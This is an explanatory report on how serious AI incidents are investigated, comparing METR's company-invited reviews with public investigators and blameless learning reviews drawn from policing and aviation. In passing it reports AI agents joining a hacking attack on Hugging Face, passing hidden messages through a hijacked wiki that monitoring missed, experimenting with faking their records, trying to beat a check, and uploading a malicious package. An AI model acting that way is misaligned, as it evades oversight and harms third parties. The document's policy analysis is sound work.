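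OpenAI's contract with the investigators also gave it a redaction right, which let it remove anything from their report that was not already public, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. The private version of the report quoted more than 100 passages from agents' chains of thought. OpenAI allowed only 30 of these in the public version, to protect its intellectual property, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed figures on the agents' budgets, technical details of how their working environments restarted, and some background on how it had trained and used the main model. According to the report's opening, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted.

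Readers have to take METR's word for that, but they know where material is missing. The effect of ordinary editing is harder to see. OpenAI sent comments or redactions on August 2, 12, 20 and 24, and METR changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone partly in response. METR stands by its substantive claims, but acknowledges in a footnote that it knew it might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced its judgement during drafting, editing and redaction.

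### Is this independence?

Critics of these terms point out that three people had six days to study one of the most complicated incidents on record, and were limited to dates and questions that the company under investigation had agreed to. They also object to the use of Sol, because a model that joined the attack might be too forgiving of other agents that did the same, a worry METR partly shares. The most serious complaint is that OpenAI gets public credit for an independent investigation while controlling much of what the investigators may say, since it could edit the report and can decline to invite METR next time. Some critics think the investigators should have withdrawn or refused to sign the report once they learned that the agents' coordination predated the material they could see.

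The critics are describing the risk of capture, in which investigators come to serve the interests of those they investigate. METR's footnote shows that the pressure is real. It would probably lead investigators to soften their wording or fail to press a question, and would be unlikely to produce a false finding.

The investigators reply that they disclosed the limits on their work, including the awkward one in the footnote, and that their conclusions hold within those limits. The report supports them on some points. Its account of the agents' goals differs from OpenAI's, and OpenAI did not or could not remove it. The report also shows that the agents were trying to beat a check OpenAI never ran. If the team had withdrawn, the public would have had only the accounts of OpenAI and Hugging Face, and Hugging Face couldn't see the agents' reasoning.

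METR's description of the exercise as an excellent precedent seems too generous. The early involvement, unedited transcripts and repeat visits are worth copying, but another developer could just as easily cite the case to justify offering investigators six days and a list of questions that leaves out its staff.

### Anthropic's agreements with METR

METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. In October 2025 it read both the full and the public drafts of a report on sabotage by Anthropic's models and asked for evidence that wasn't in either. METR (2025) judged Anthropic's redactions to be justified on balance. METR (2026) made a similar comparison for Claude Opus 4.6, assessing the redactions against four criteria and trying to mark where its own conclusions relied on non-public evidence. An outsider who has read both versions can at least tell the public whether a company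 is hiding something important.

METR then extended this kind of work to several companies at once in a pilot study of the risk from misaligned models. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from the redactions noted in the report, no participating company redacted anything important to METR's conclusions.

On September 9, Anthropic announced an agreement to have METR investigate the four incidents in its cyber tests. The agreement is much broader than OpenAI's. METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. Anthropic says it intends to allow as much time as METR considers necessary.

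METR may also be the first to thoroughly examine the January incident involving Opus 4.6, of which Anthropic had made only a preliminary assessment. Anthropic has published the transcript of the run in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package, so people without an invitation can check at least that part of Anthropic's account.

In October Anthropic announced new terms for independent evaluators, with access closer to an employee's. That month METR published a review conducted under the earlier terms, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report, and Anthropic could redact any part of their review or veto its publication. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They describe the review as fairly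 lightweight and expect different terms in future.

### More access, more redaction

METR had far more access for its next report on Anthropic, but the public saw much less of the evidence. METR was studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, not investigating an incident. The speedup matters because a developer whose models help to build their successors may have less time to notice problems. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, ending in late October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test results, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. As at OpenAI, METR took no payment but accepted free use of the company's models.

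In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative from the report. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

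METR tried to reduce the effect of the cuts by publishing its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But some of the cuts were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. Much of the missing evidence was also open to several interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it, so readers would especially benefit from seeing it for themselves.

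The benchmark results that METR did publish are less conclusive. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. That figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR did the analysis, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. Someone with only these numbers could reasonably doubt that the pace of Anthropic's progress has doubled. METR may well be right, but outsiders can't tell how much the unpublished evidence should reassure them.

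Even so, the public learned something from METR's access that it would not otherwise have learned. METR read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version as less confident. Anthropic's central estimate there was just under 2, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated from the private numbers that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have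 crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from that review too, but the published version still included this criticism.

The subject matter probably explains much of the contrast with the Hugging Face case. OpenAI could let investigators describe what its agents had done without helping competitors much. Anthropic's evidence was about how it does research, which is what a competitor would most like to know. An incident investigation would face the same difficulty if it tried to trace an agent's behaviour back to its training, which METR wanted to do in principle but could not do at OpenAI.

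The investigation of the Claude incidents may face the same problem. METR had apparently not published its findings by early December. If the eight weeks began when Anthropic announced the agreement, they ended in early November, so METR and Anthropic may have extended the agreement.

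## The case for a public investigator with legal powers

Supporters of a public investigator object to arrangements like METR's, however good its work is, because they think whoever is under investigation should not choose the investigator, set the scope or make the redactions. An investigator with legal powers could open an investigation without being invited.

The Canadian province of Ontario applied this reasoning to its police in 1990. After an outcry over police shootings of Black people, a provincial task force concluded that police forces should not investigate such cases themselves. The province set up a civilian agency, the Special Investigations Unit, to do it.

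### The powers it would need

A public investigator first has to hear about an incident. Ontario's police must notify the Special Investigations Unit immediately when someone dies or is seriously hurt, when an officer fires at a person, or when someone accuses an officer of sexual assault. A shooting is hard to overlook, but AI agents can misbehave for months before anyone notices. In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and passed messages to each other there for two months, in about 18,000 posts. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, outside researchers found the posts, which none of the monitoring in place had caught. A developer can't report what it hasn't noticed, so the investigator would also have to take reports from victims, researchers and employees.

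The investigator also needs the power to order a company to preserve evidence. After the Hugging Face attack, such an order could have required OpenAI to keep a copy of its research model that investigators could run in a secure setting. Under Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, which covers high-risk systems such as software that screens job applicants, a provider must tell the authorities before altering a system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause of an incident.

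A public investigator could also be given compelled access, a legal power to obtain records, systems or testimony without the holder's consent. METR had to rely on OpenAI for its missing transcripts, but an investigator with a subpoena could have demanded them.

Interviews could establish why OpenAI's on-call staff advised letting the test run in June. American employees would keep their right not to incriminate themselves. Ontario goes further and lets the officer under investigation decline an interview, though officers who were only witnesses must answer questions. The power to compel witnesses would probably be enough in most AI cases, because few of the engineers involved would be suspected of a crime.

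Finally, the investigator has to control what it publishes. Federal law lets the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, disclose even a trade secret to protect health and safety. The NTSB must first give the company a chance to comment, but the company has no redaction right like the one OpenAI had over METR's report.

### Four public bodies

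The table compares the NTSB and the Special Investigations Unit with two other bodies. The Independent Office for Police Conduct investigates the police in England and Wales. The Cyber Safety Review Board examined major hacking incidents in the United States from 2022 until early 2025.

| Body | How it gets its cases | What it can compel | What it produces |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| National Transportation Safety Board | Aircraft operators must report accidents at once; the board chooses which road crashes to investigate | Documents, testimony and inspection of equipment | A public report with a probable cause and non-binding recommendations |
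| Special Investigations Unit, Ontario | Police must notify it immediately | Notes and interviews from witness officers, but not from the officer under investigation | Criminal charges, or normally a public report explaining why there are none |
| Independent Office for Police Conduct | Forces must refer deaths and serious injuries; the office decides who investigates | Its investigators can use police powers, and officers must cooperate as witnesses | Findings, referrals to prosecutors and directions to hold disciplinary hearings |
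| Cyber Safety Review Board | The government chose the incidents | Nothing | Public reports with recommendations |

The two police bodies mainly establish whether an officer committed a crime or broke the rules, while the NTSB tries to explain why an accident happened. An AI investigator could be asked to do both, but witnesses tend to be cautious about helping to explain an event when the same investigator is also looking for wrongdoing. Neither police body can be led by a former police officer, but both employ former officers as investigators, which may affect the findings.

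The Cyber Safety Review Board was the closest to an AI investigator, and it had the weakest legal position. It existed under an executive order, and its members were government officials and security experts from private companies. Its best-known report, from April 2024, covered a Chinese intrusion into Microsoft's email service. Microsoft had published an explanation of how the hackers probably obtained a crucial digital key. It admitted to the board in November 2023 that this explanation was inaccurate, but did not correct it publicly until March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked about it. The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate.

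Microsoft cooperated voluntarily, and the board could have done little if it had refused. The Department of Homeland Security had drafted a bill to establish the board by statute and have it conduct "independent and impartial reviews" (DHS, 2023), but Congress did not pass it. The board was investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against telephone companies, when the new Trump administration dismissed its members by memo in January 2025, and it never published a report on the campaign.

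Some members of Congress now want to create a new review board, DiMolfetta (2026) reported on November 18 in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*. A board created by statute would be harder to abolish than its predecessor, since a memo would no longer be enough. But without subpoena power, it would depend on companies' goodwill, much as METR does.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

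On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo, with its own experimental driving system, and a safety operator sat behind the wheel. The next day, Tempe's police chief told the *San Francisco Chronicle* that the collision would have been difficult to avoid whether a computer or a person was driving. The NTSB reached a very different conclusion 20 months later.

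Its investigators used the car's stored data to reconstruct what the software had detected and how it had responded. The radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car still had time to stop. The software then switched several times between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. With each switch, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it repeatedly failed to detect that she was moving into the car's lane. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

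With 1.2 seconds left, the software determined that a collision was imminent, but it did not brake. Uber's engineers had programmed a one-second pause, in which the system checked the danger and the operator could take over, because the company worried that false alarms would make its cars brake for no reason. The pause ended with 0.2 seconds left. The operator, who had been looking at a phone, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour.

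The investigators also looked at decisions Uber had made months earlier. Uber had set Volvo's emergency braking to switch off whenever the experimental system was driving. It had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, and managers rarely checked the in-car video that would have shown operators using their phones. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and poor supervision of operators among the contributing factors. It also criticised Arizona's oversight of testing. Prosecutors had separately decided that Uber was not criminally liable, and the operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

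This account covers both the machine's decisions and the company's, and nobody has yet given one like it for the Hugging Face attack. It also includes something close to a rerun of the crash. Volvo simulated 20 versions with its emergency braking switched on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them and slowed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. Uber also ran a simulation, and reported that its updated software would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Even an investigator with a subpoena may have to rely on companies to run their own systems, and both of these companies had an interest in the results.

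The comparison with a modern agent has limits. Uber's software recorded a label and a predicted path for each object, and the one-second pause was a rule that an engineer could find and read. A language model has no comparable list of rules, and its chain of thought may not show why it acted.

### Duties to report an incident

Lawmakers have so far focused on making developers report incidents. Officials learn from a report that something happened, but they may still have no way to find out why.

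| Law or bill | Status in early December 2026 | Deadline | What officials can do next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | In force | "Without undue delay" | Demand documents and model access, and impose fines |
| California's SB 53 | In force | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Sue over a missing report |
| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect on January 1, 2027 | 72 hours | Sue over a missing or false report |
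| AI Incident Reporting Act | Introduced in the House in June | Seven days | Inform Congress of the most serious threats within 48 hours |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House in July | 72 hours | Suspend or restrict a model in an emergency |

California's SB 53 requires developers of the most powerful AI models to report certain incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The category for loss of control applies only if someone dies or is injured, so it would not cover the Hugging Face attack. Another category covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. OpenAI's agents experimented with faking their records, but the deception must also demonstrate a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which the law defines in terms of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage. A company could dispute whether an incident met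 that test. The law also gives the office no new power to demand transcripts or interview staff.

The federal AI Incident Reporting Act would cover more. According to PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026), developers would have to tell the Commerce Department when a model tried to evade human oversight or bypass safeguards, even if no one had been injured. Representative Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican who introduced the bill, calls it an early-warning mechanism. The FRONTIER Act is similar and would also count a model's escape from its developer's control, even if no harm followed. But it would give the Commerce Department no subpoena power to investigate the reported incidents, and it would displace the incident-reporting rules in California and New York.

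Moran has also sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act with Ted Lieu, a California Democrat. That bill would address preservation more directly by requiring developers to keep forensic records as well as report incidents, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). In the Senate, Mark Warner introduced a separate bill on July 21 to improve how the government tracks AI safety and security incidents. AIP's *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* (2026) lists no co-sponsors for it. None of these federal bills had become law by early December, and any that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends in January will lapse and need to be reintroduced.

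The EU's reporting duty is already in force, but it has gaps too. OpenAI has signed the EU's code of practice, which allows five days to report a cybersecurity breach and 15 to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Misbehaviour that does no measurable harm has no obvious deadline, as The Next Web pointed out in its report on the German wiki. The European Commission confirmed that it had received OpenAI's report on the wiki but would not say when, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI filed it without undue delay.

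### The European Commission's powers

The European Commission comes closest to the investigator that supporters want. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it has been able since August 2, 2026 to demand documents, obtain access to models, require corrective measures and impose fines. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

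The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) describes the Commission's power to ask for a model's source code, its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and access to the computers that host it. Investigators can inspect and change the system's state while they interact with the model, and may get at least as much access as the company's own employees. METR had no comparable access at OpenAI.

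The Commission also decides whether to publish material in the case file that a company claims is secret. It can do so if it finds that an overriding interest justifies publication, but the company gets at least a week to object, under the rules reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). Still, the procedure is designed to show whether a company broke the AI Act, so its findings might not explain much about the incident. The Act's provisions on general-purpose models also give the Commission no explicit power to make an individual engineer give an interview.

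The Commission is using its new powers to look into the summer's incidents. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both handed over documents voluntarily, but that the Commission's AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. On December 4, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations of both companies could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson who would confirm only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. Opening proceedings would be a step towards a possible fine, but the Commission can use its other powers without doing so.

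The companies may have a good legal defence. Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market or into service, and OpenAI never released the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the incident probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules. He thinks this is a design flaw in the law, because developers run their most demanding tests before release. He contrasts it with aviation, where investigators cover test flights too.

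People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI systems, reads the exemption as covering only the period before any deployment, including deployment inside the company. On that reading, a developer could lose the exemption by having its own staff use an unreleased model, and the exemption would be a weaker defence for tests of a model already on sale. Unfortunately, the companies' argument is strongest for OpenAI's research model, the one that most needs explaining.

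### Congress and the existing agencies

American lawmakers have also started asking questions. In September, Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, opened an inquiry through a Senate subcommittee and sent OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, 16 questions to answer by October 1. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, sent his own letter. According to TechSpot, it included questions about earlier containment failures and the restrictions on independent investigators. METR's agreement with OpenAI had excluded much of this.

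A senator's letter doesn't compel an answer, but a committee can issue a subpoena. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) describes House Democrats' plans for a select committee on AI with subpoena power. At a hearing on December 2, Democrats promised to begin investigations in January. Committees can get executives to testify in public, which may be the quickest way to find out who made a decision. But committee members have little time and strong political incentives, and few of them could tell whether a set of transcripts was complete.

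Republicans at the hearing doubted that new laws were needed. Johnson (2026), in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*, reports that Representative Eric Burlison wanted to know where existing laws fell short before Congress wrote new ones. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours new technology, argued that the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents "trace back to human decisions" about sandboxes, passwords and supervision, and that the law can hold people responsible for those decisions.

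Chilson has a point about the Federal Trade Commission. The consumer protection agency can already compel companies to produce documents and testimony when it investigates unfair or deceptive practices, including poor data security. But it would look for breaches of consumer law, and it has no duty to examine every serious AI incident or publish what happened. Criminal law fits even less well. The main federal hacking statute applies only if someone intended the unauthorised access, and in many of these cases no person told the agent to break in.

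### Objections

The most practical objection is that governments lack the expertise. Before the Commission's enforcement powers took effect, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, and they had many duties besides investigating incidents. The Commission can appoint outside experts, including members of the 60-person panel described in the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. One member, Hjalmar Wijk, investigated the Hugging Face attack for METR. But the Commission must consider whether an expert has had a contract with an AI developer in the previous year, and people who know these systems well often have had one.

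The National Transportation Safety Board gets technical help by making companies parties to its investigations. The companies' engineers contribute under the board's direction, but their lawyers and insurers may not take part. This gives the board expertise it couldn't afford to keep on staff, though it also gives the company an early view of the evidence. The same arrangement would probably work for AI, provided that the investigators could check the engineers' work.

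Delay is a harder problem. METR published four weeks after it started at OpenAI, while the NTSB took 20 months to investigate the Tempe crash. In that time, a developer may have replaced the model several times. The NTSB did issue a preliminary report about two months after the crash, and an AI investigator could do the same. Setting up the investigator would take longer. Burlison warned that a regulation might take two or three years to write, by which time the technology would look entirely different. White reports in *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents* that, at the same hearing, the security specialist Nicholas Leiserson complained about gaps in cyber-incident reporting because the government had still not implemented a law that Congress passed in 2022. For the next few incidents, invited investigators may be the only ones who can start quickly.

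Companies also worry about leaks. A government office with copies of model weights and working methods for breaking into networks would attract spies. The EU requires outside experts to keep information confidential and follow security protocols, and investigators could reduce the risk further by examining the most sensitive material on the company's premises. EU rules also let the Commission make a developer turn off logging of the investigators' access where confidentiality requires it. That stops the company from watching the investigation, but it removes a record that could expose an intruder using an investigator's account.

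Companies leak information too, sometimes to their own advantage. In 2018 the NTSB removed Tesla as a party to an investigation of a fatal crash because the company had released information about it. An investigator with legal powers can at least impose that kind of penalty.

Political control worries people who might otherwise support a public body. The Cyber Safety Review Board lost all its members during an investigation, and a statute offers only partial protection against that. The NTSB is protected by statute, but the White House dismissed its vice chair in May 2025, and in June 2026 the Supreme Court ended the legal protections against removal for officials at agencies of this kind. The European Commission is also a political body, and has to consider Europe's relations with the United States when it investigates American companies. Having investigators in more than one country would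 make it harder for any government to suppress a case, but they would need to agree on who gets the evidence first, and AI has no international rules for this like those in aviation.

The last objection is that companies will be less candid when an admission could lead to a fine. OpenAI's and Anthropic's most embarrassing admissions so far were voluntary. Under legal threat, employees might write less down and let lawyers answer for them. The NTSB reduces this problem because it can't impose fines and its reports are not admissible in lawsuits for damages. The Commission offers less reassurance because it receives companies' incident reports and can also fine them. Its reporting template does make clear that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes.

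People would probably be somewhat less candid under the European arrangement. But voluntary disclosure has not explained the June decision, and with a subpoena an investigator could at least question the staff involved.

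## The case for reviews that seek lessons rather than blame

A subpoena can force engineers to appear, but those who could lose a job or a lawsuit over an answer still have good reason to say as little as possible. Some reformers therefore care more about the purpose of an investigation than about who runs it. They want at least one inquiry after a serious incident to focus on changes that would prevent a repeat rather than on punishment.

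Some police departments already review uses of force to learn from them. Thacher (2020), in *The Learning Model of Use of Force Reviews*, distinguishes two ways of reviewing a shooting or a death in custody. Under the compliance model, reviewers compare what the officer did with the department's rules. Under the learning model, they also consider what else the officer could have done, and how dispatchers, trainers, supervisors and equipment limited the officer's options. Thacher would keep the rules but doubts that they can cover much. Departments can ban warning shots, but most of an officer's decisions depend on circumstances that nobody could list in advance.

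### The death of James Chasse

Thacher's main example is the death of James Chasse in Portland, Oregon, in September 2006. Two transit officers saw Chasse, who was having a schizophrenic episode, behaving oddly near a bus stop and took him for a drug user. When they approached he ran, and Officer Chris Humphreys, who was a hundred pounds heavier, knocked him down and fell on or near him. Three officers fought to restrain him, and one used a Taser. Paramedics found his vital signs normal and left the police to decide whether he should go to hospital. The officers carried him, still struggling, thirty or forty feet to a patrol car and drove him to jail, where nurses refused to accept him. He stopped breathing on the way to hospital and died. His ribs had broken in 27 places, and some fragments had punctured his lungs.

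Under the rules, the officers had done little wrong. A grand jury brought no charges. The bureau's training staff thought that suspected public urination didn't justify a foot chase. The transit commander replied that Humphreys had reasonably suspected more than that and was doing the proactive work the division expected. Most of the review board agreed with the commander. The only discipline was 80 hours of unpaid leave for Humphreys and a sergeant, who had not told the paramedics about the Taser or recognised that Chasse needed medical transport.

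Reviewers found much more when they looked for ways the death could have been avoided. Humphreys had received only two hours of training on mental illness, almost two years earlier, and the bureau decided to give all uniformed officers and sergeants forty hours. Outside consultants noted that the officers could have driven the car to Chasse instead of carrying him to it. Carrying him had probably pushed his broken ribs into his lungs, but no rule required them to do otherwise. The consultants also saw the commander's defence of Humphreys as a warning about the transit division, whose officers came from more than a dozen agencies and policed more aggressively than the bureau wanted. The bureau soon replaced the division's leaders.

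Other Portland reviews traced shootings to equipment and dispatch. One officer opened fire because he thought colleagues he couldn't see were in danger. The special team on the perimeter had been using a different radio frequency. In another case, police killed a patient in a mental hospital after staff called them to deal with his agitation. Reviewers concluded that officers should never have gone. Disciplining the officers would have left the radios and the call-out policy unchanged.

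### The Lex Street review

A sentinel event review applies the same idea to several organisations at once. The participants volunteer to examine a serious error that they all had a part in, and agree not to punish anyone for it. *Applying Sentinel Event Reviews to Policing* (Hollway and Grunwald, 2019) describes one of the first such reviews in American criminal justice. Hollway also ran the review, so he had an interest in finding it worthwhile.

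In December 2000, four gunmen killed seven people and badly wounded three in a house on Lex Street in Philadelphia. Police arrested four men based on a confession from one of them, Jermel Lewis, and a survivor's identifications. Three weeks after Lewis confessed, another man, Shihean Black, confessed to the same murders. The first four stayed in jail for 18 months, until a reporter revealed that police knew of another possible suspect and a judge refused to delay the trial a second time. Prosecutors then dropped the charges against the four men, who were all innocent.

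The review began in 2014, after the lawsuits had ended. Its 13 members included people from the police, the district attorney's office and the courts, three defence lawyers, and a reporter who had covered the case. None of the agencies would show its files to the others, so Hollway's centre at the University of Pennsylvania collected them all. The centre's staff and outside specialists interviewed 20 people, taking each through events moment by moment to learn what they had known at the time. The reviewers received the results without names.

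The reviewers agreed on eight contributing causes. One was a vacancy in the homicide division, which normally had two layers of supervision so that someone at a distance from the detectives could question their evidence. Another concerned Black's confession. The reviewers found that a judge had allowed the prosecutor to withhold it for a time to protect a federal gun investigation, though some defence lawyers thought he had hidden it illegally. Nobody wrote the permission down, so when the case moved to a second judge, that judge didn't know to press for disclosure.

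The reviewers recommended that judges use a checklist when handing over a case, that someone outside the investigation give a second opinion on every felony confession, and that police record all interrogations.

It is much less clear what changed. Before the review began, the police had agreed to record homicide interrogations, but they still hadn't fully done so when it ended. Hollway (2021), in *Instilling a Culture of Continuous Learning from Criminal Justice Systems Errors*, reports that the agencies formed a standing team and completed a second review, of George Cortez's wrongful murder conviction, which produced 20 recommendations. But he doesn't name any Lex Street recommendation that an agency had carried out. Members of the team told him that resistance to change and the chain of command made it hard to act on their proposals.

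The review also had gaps in its evidence. About half the people invited to an interview refused, including police officers with important roles. The prosecutor was terminally ill and couldn't take part, and the reviewers decided not to speculate about why he hadn't told the second judge about the confession. They also chose not to interview the four jailed men and their families, to avoid adding to their trauma. That was kind, but it was a serious loss because Lewis's confession had none of the usual warning signs of a false one, and he was the obvious person to ask why he had made it.

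### Keeping blame and learning apart

Hollway and Grunwald accept that some people should still face discipline. They suggest looking for causes in the system first, then applying two tests to anyone who departed from training or policy. The intentionality test is whether the person meant to break the rule. The substitution test is whether a competent colleague with similar training could have done the same. Someone who broke the rule unintentionally, in a way that a competent colleague could have, needs support. A deliberate breach that a competent colleague might also have committed usually calls for coaching. A deliberate breach that a competent colleague would not have committed calls for discipline or dismissal.

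The substitution test would be useful for reviewing OpenAI's decision in June 2026 to let its hacking test continue. If other trained responders would also have let it run after seeing the same alert, replacing the people on call would achieve very little.

People will speak freely to one inquiry only if they trust that their words won't reach another. The U.S. Supreme Court gave American police officers some protection in *Garrity v. New Jersey* (1967), which bars prosecutors from using the answers officers must give their employer against them. In 1968 the Court also sided with a New York policeman whom the city had fired for refusing to waive his immunity.

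This may harm the injured person or their family. The officer's fullest account could be the best evidence of a crime, and the jury in a criminal trial won't hear it. *Garrity* doesn't stop a family from using the statement in a suit for damages, but they have to obtain it first.

Air crash investigations have a different kind of separation. The U.S. Code keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's reports out of suits for damages, but courts usually admit the facts its investigators found, such as the condition of the wreckage. In the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association's *The Impact of NTSB Reports in Civil Litigation*, James Anderson, a lawyer who mainly handles fatal aviation accidents, writes that manufacturers often take part in the investigation. A dead pilot's family rarely does, and may see little of the evidence until the investigation is over.

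The rule helps the family if the board has wrongly blamed the pilot, but if the board has blamed the manufacturer, the family must prove the point again with its own experts. Those experts must also be careful about relying on the board's report. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a helicopter case in which the judge threw out the parts of an expert's statement that drew on the report. Companies value the rule, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *In Re Air Crash Disaster at Sioux City, Iowa* (1991) shows. General Electric and United Airlines asked the judge in that case to exclude the board's report, which the plaintiffs wanted to show the jury.

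Sentinel event reviews in criminal justice generally have no such protection. The Philadelphia team wanted to examine the overturned murder conviction of Eugene Gilyard, who was suing the city. His lawyer wouldn't promise not to demand the team's interviews, so the team shelved the case. It chose Cortez's instead, partly because he had died and a lawsuit was unlikely. Hollway calls litigation the largest obstacle to these reviews. Reviewers who have to wait until the victim has settled or died will often be too late to prevent the next case.

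Hollway and Grunwald propose a law like those that protect doctors' reviews of one another's mistakes. Plaintiffs couldn't use what people told the reviewers, but could still seek the same facts through the courts. Such a law would suit AI companies too, because *Garrity* doesn't cover private employees. A company can promise not to discipline its engineers, but it can't promise that a prosecutor or an injured customer won't use what they say. The protection should cover only interviews and analysis, though. If it also covered transcripts and logs, a company could hide them by handing them to reviewers.

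### The choice in an AI case

A developer can retrain or withdraw a model but can't punish it in any useful sense, because a model has no job or money to lose. Blame therefore falls on the people who built, tested and deployed the model, and on their companies.

This makes a review without blame easier in one respect, since only the humans need reassurance before they talk. But the argument from aviation is weaker for AI companies. Hollway and Grunwald point out that pilots have good reason to fly safely, because they are likely to be the first people hurt in a crash, and doubt that the assumption of good faith fits policing as well as it fits aviation. An AI company's managers are usually nowhere near the harm and may profit from taking the risk.

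Imagine a chain of pharmacies uses an agent to merge duplicate patient records. The agent merges the records of two women with the same name and date of birth. One woman gets the other's dose of a blood thinner and ends up in hospital. The agent had detected that their addresses differed and had sent the merge to a pharmacist for approval. The pharmacist had 300 such requests that day and approved this one in two seconds.

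| Evidence | To decide who was at fault | To prevent a repeat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transcript | Whether the agent told the pharmacist about the addresses | How clearly it described the mismatch in this request and in others |
| Approval records | The time of this approval and who gave it | Approval times at every branch, and the bad merges that pharmacists caught |
| Company documents | Contracts, written duties and earlier warnings to managers | Staffing levels and the reasons for the screen's design |
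| Interviews | What the pharmacist and her managers knew | Why two seconds had come to seem long enough |
| Reruns | Whether the developer could have foreseen the error | Whether the agent still proposes the merge after a change to its instructions |

The patient's lawyer has to prove what happened in one case. Someone trying to prevent a repeat also needs records of near misses, including every bad merge that a pharmacist stopped in time. The company may not want to collect those records, because a lawyer could use them to show that managers knew about the danger. And if the inquiry into fault ends with the pharmacist's dismissal, her replacement will still have 300 requests a day. But a review that led only to a redesigned screen would do nothing for the patient in hospital, so she needs the inquiry into fault as well.

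### Do these reviews let organisations off?

Critics suspect that an organisation will welcome a review without blame because it can accept the lessons and then ignore them. An outside review of the Philadelphia police's response to the 2020 protests made nearly 80 recommendations. A co-author said its purpose was not to assign blame, according to KYW Newsradio's *Independent report reveals new details from civil unrest in Philly last summer*. The Police Advisory Commission, the city's civilian oversight body, complained in *PAC Releases a Statement on CNA's After Action Report* (2021) that many of the recommendations were too vague to track or measure, and that others merely described a problem and left the police to find the solution.

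The Lex Street review was open to a similar complaint. Every recommendation needed unanimous support, so each agency could veto criticism of itself. The reviewers dropped several proposals and edited almost all the others.

Departments also neglect recommendations they have agreed to consider, so the critics are right that a list of lessons is very little evidence that a department has changed. Thacher reports that in 2003, investigators found that Portland had failed to make nearly half the organisational changes its reviews proposed. In Seattle, the units responsible for more than half of the review board's proposals never reported back.

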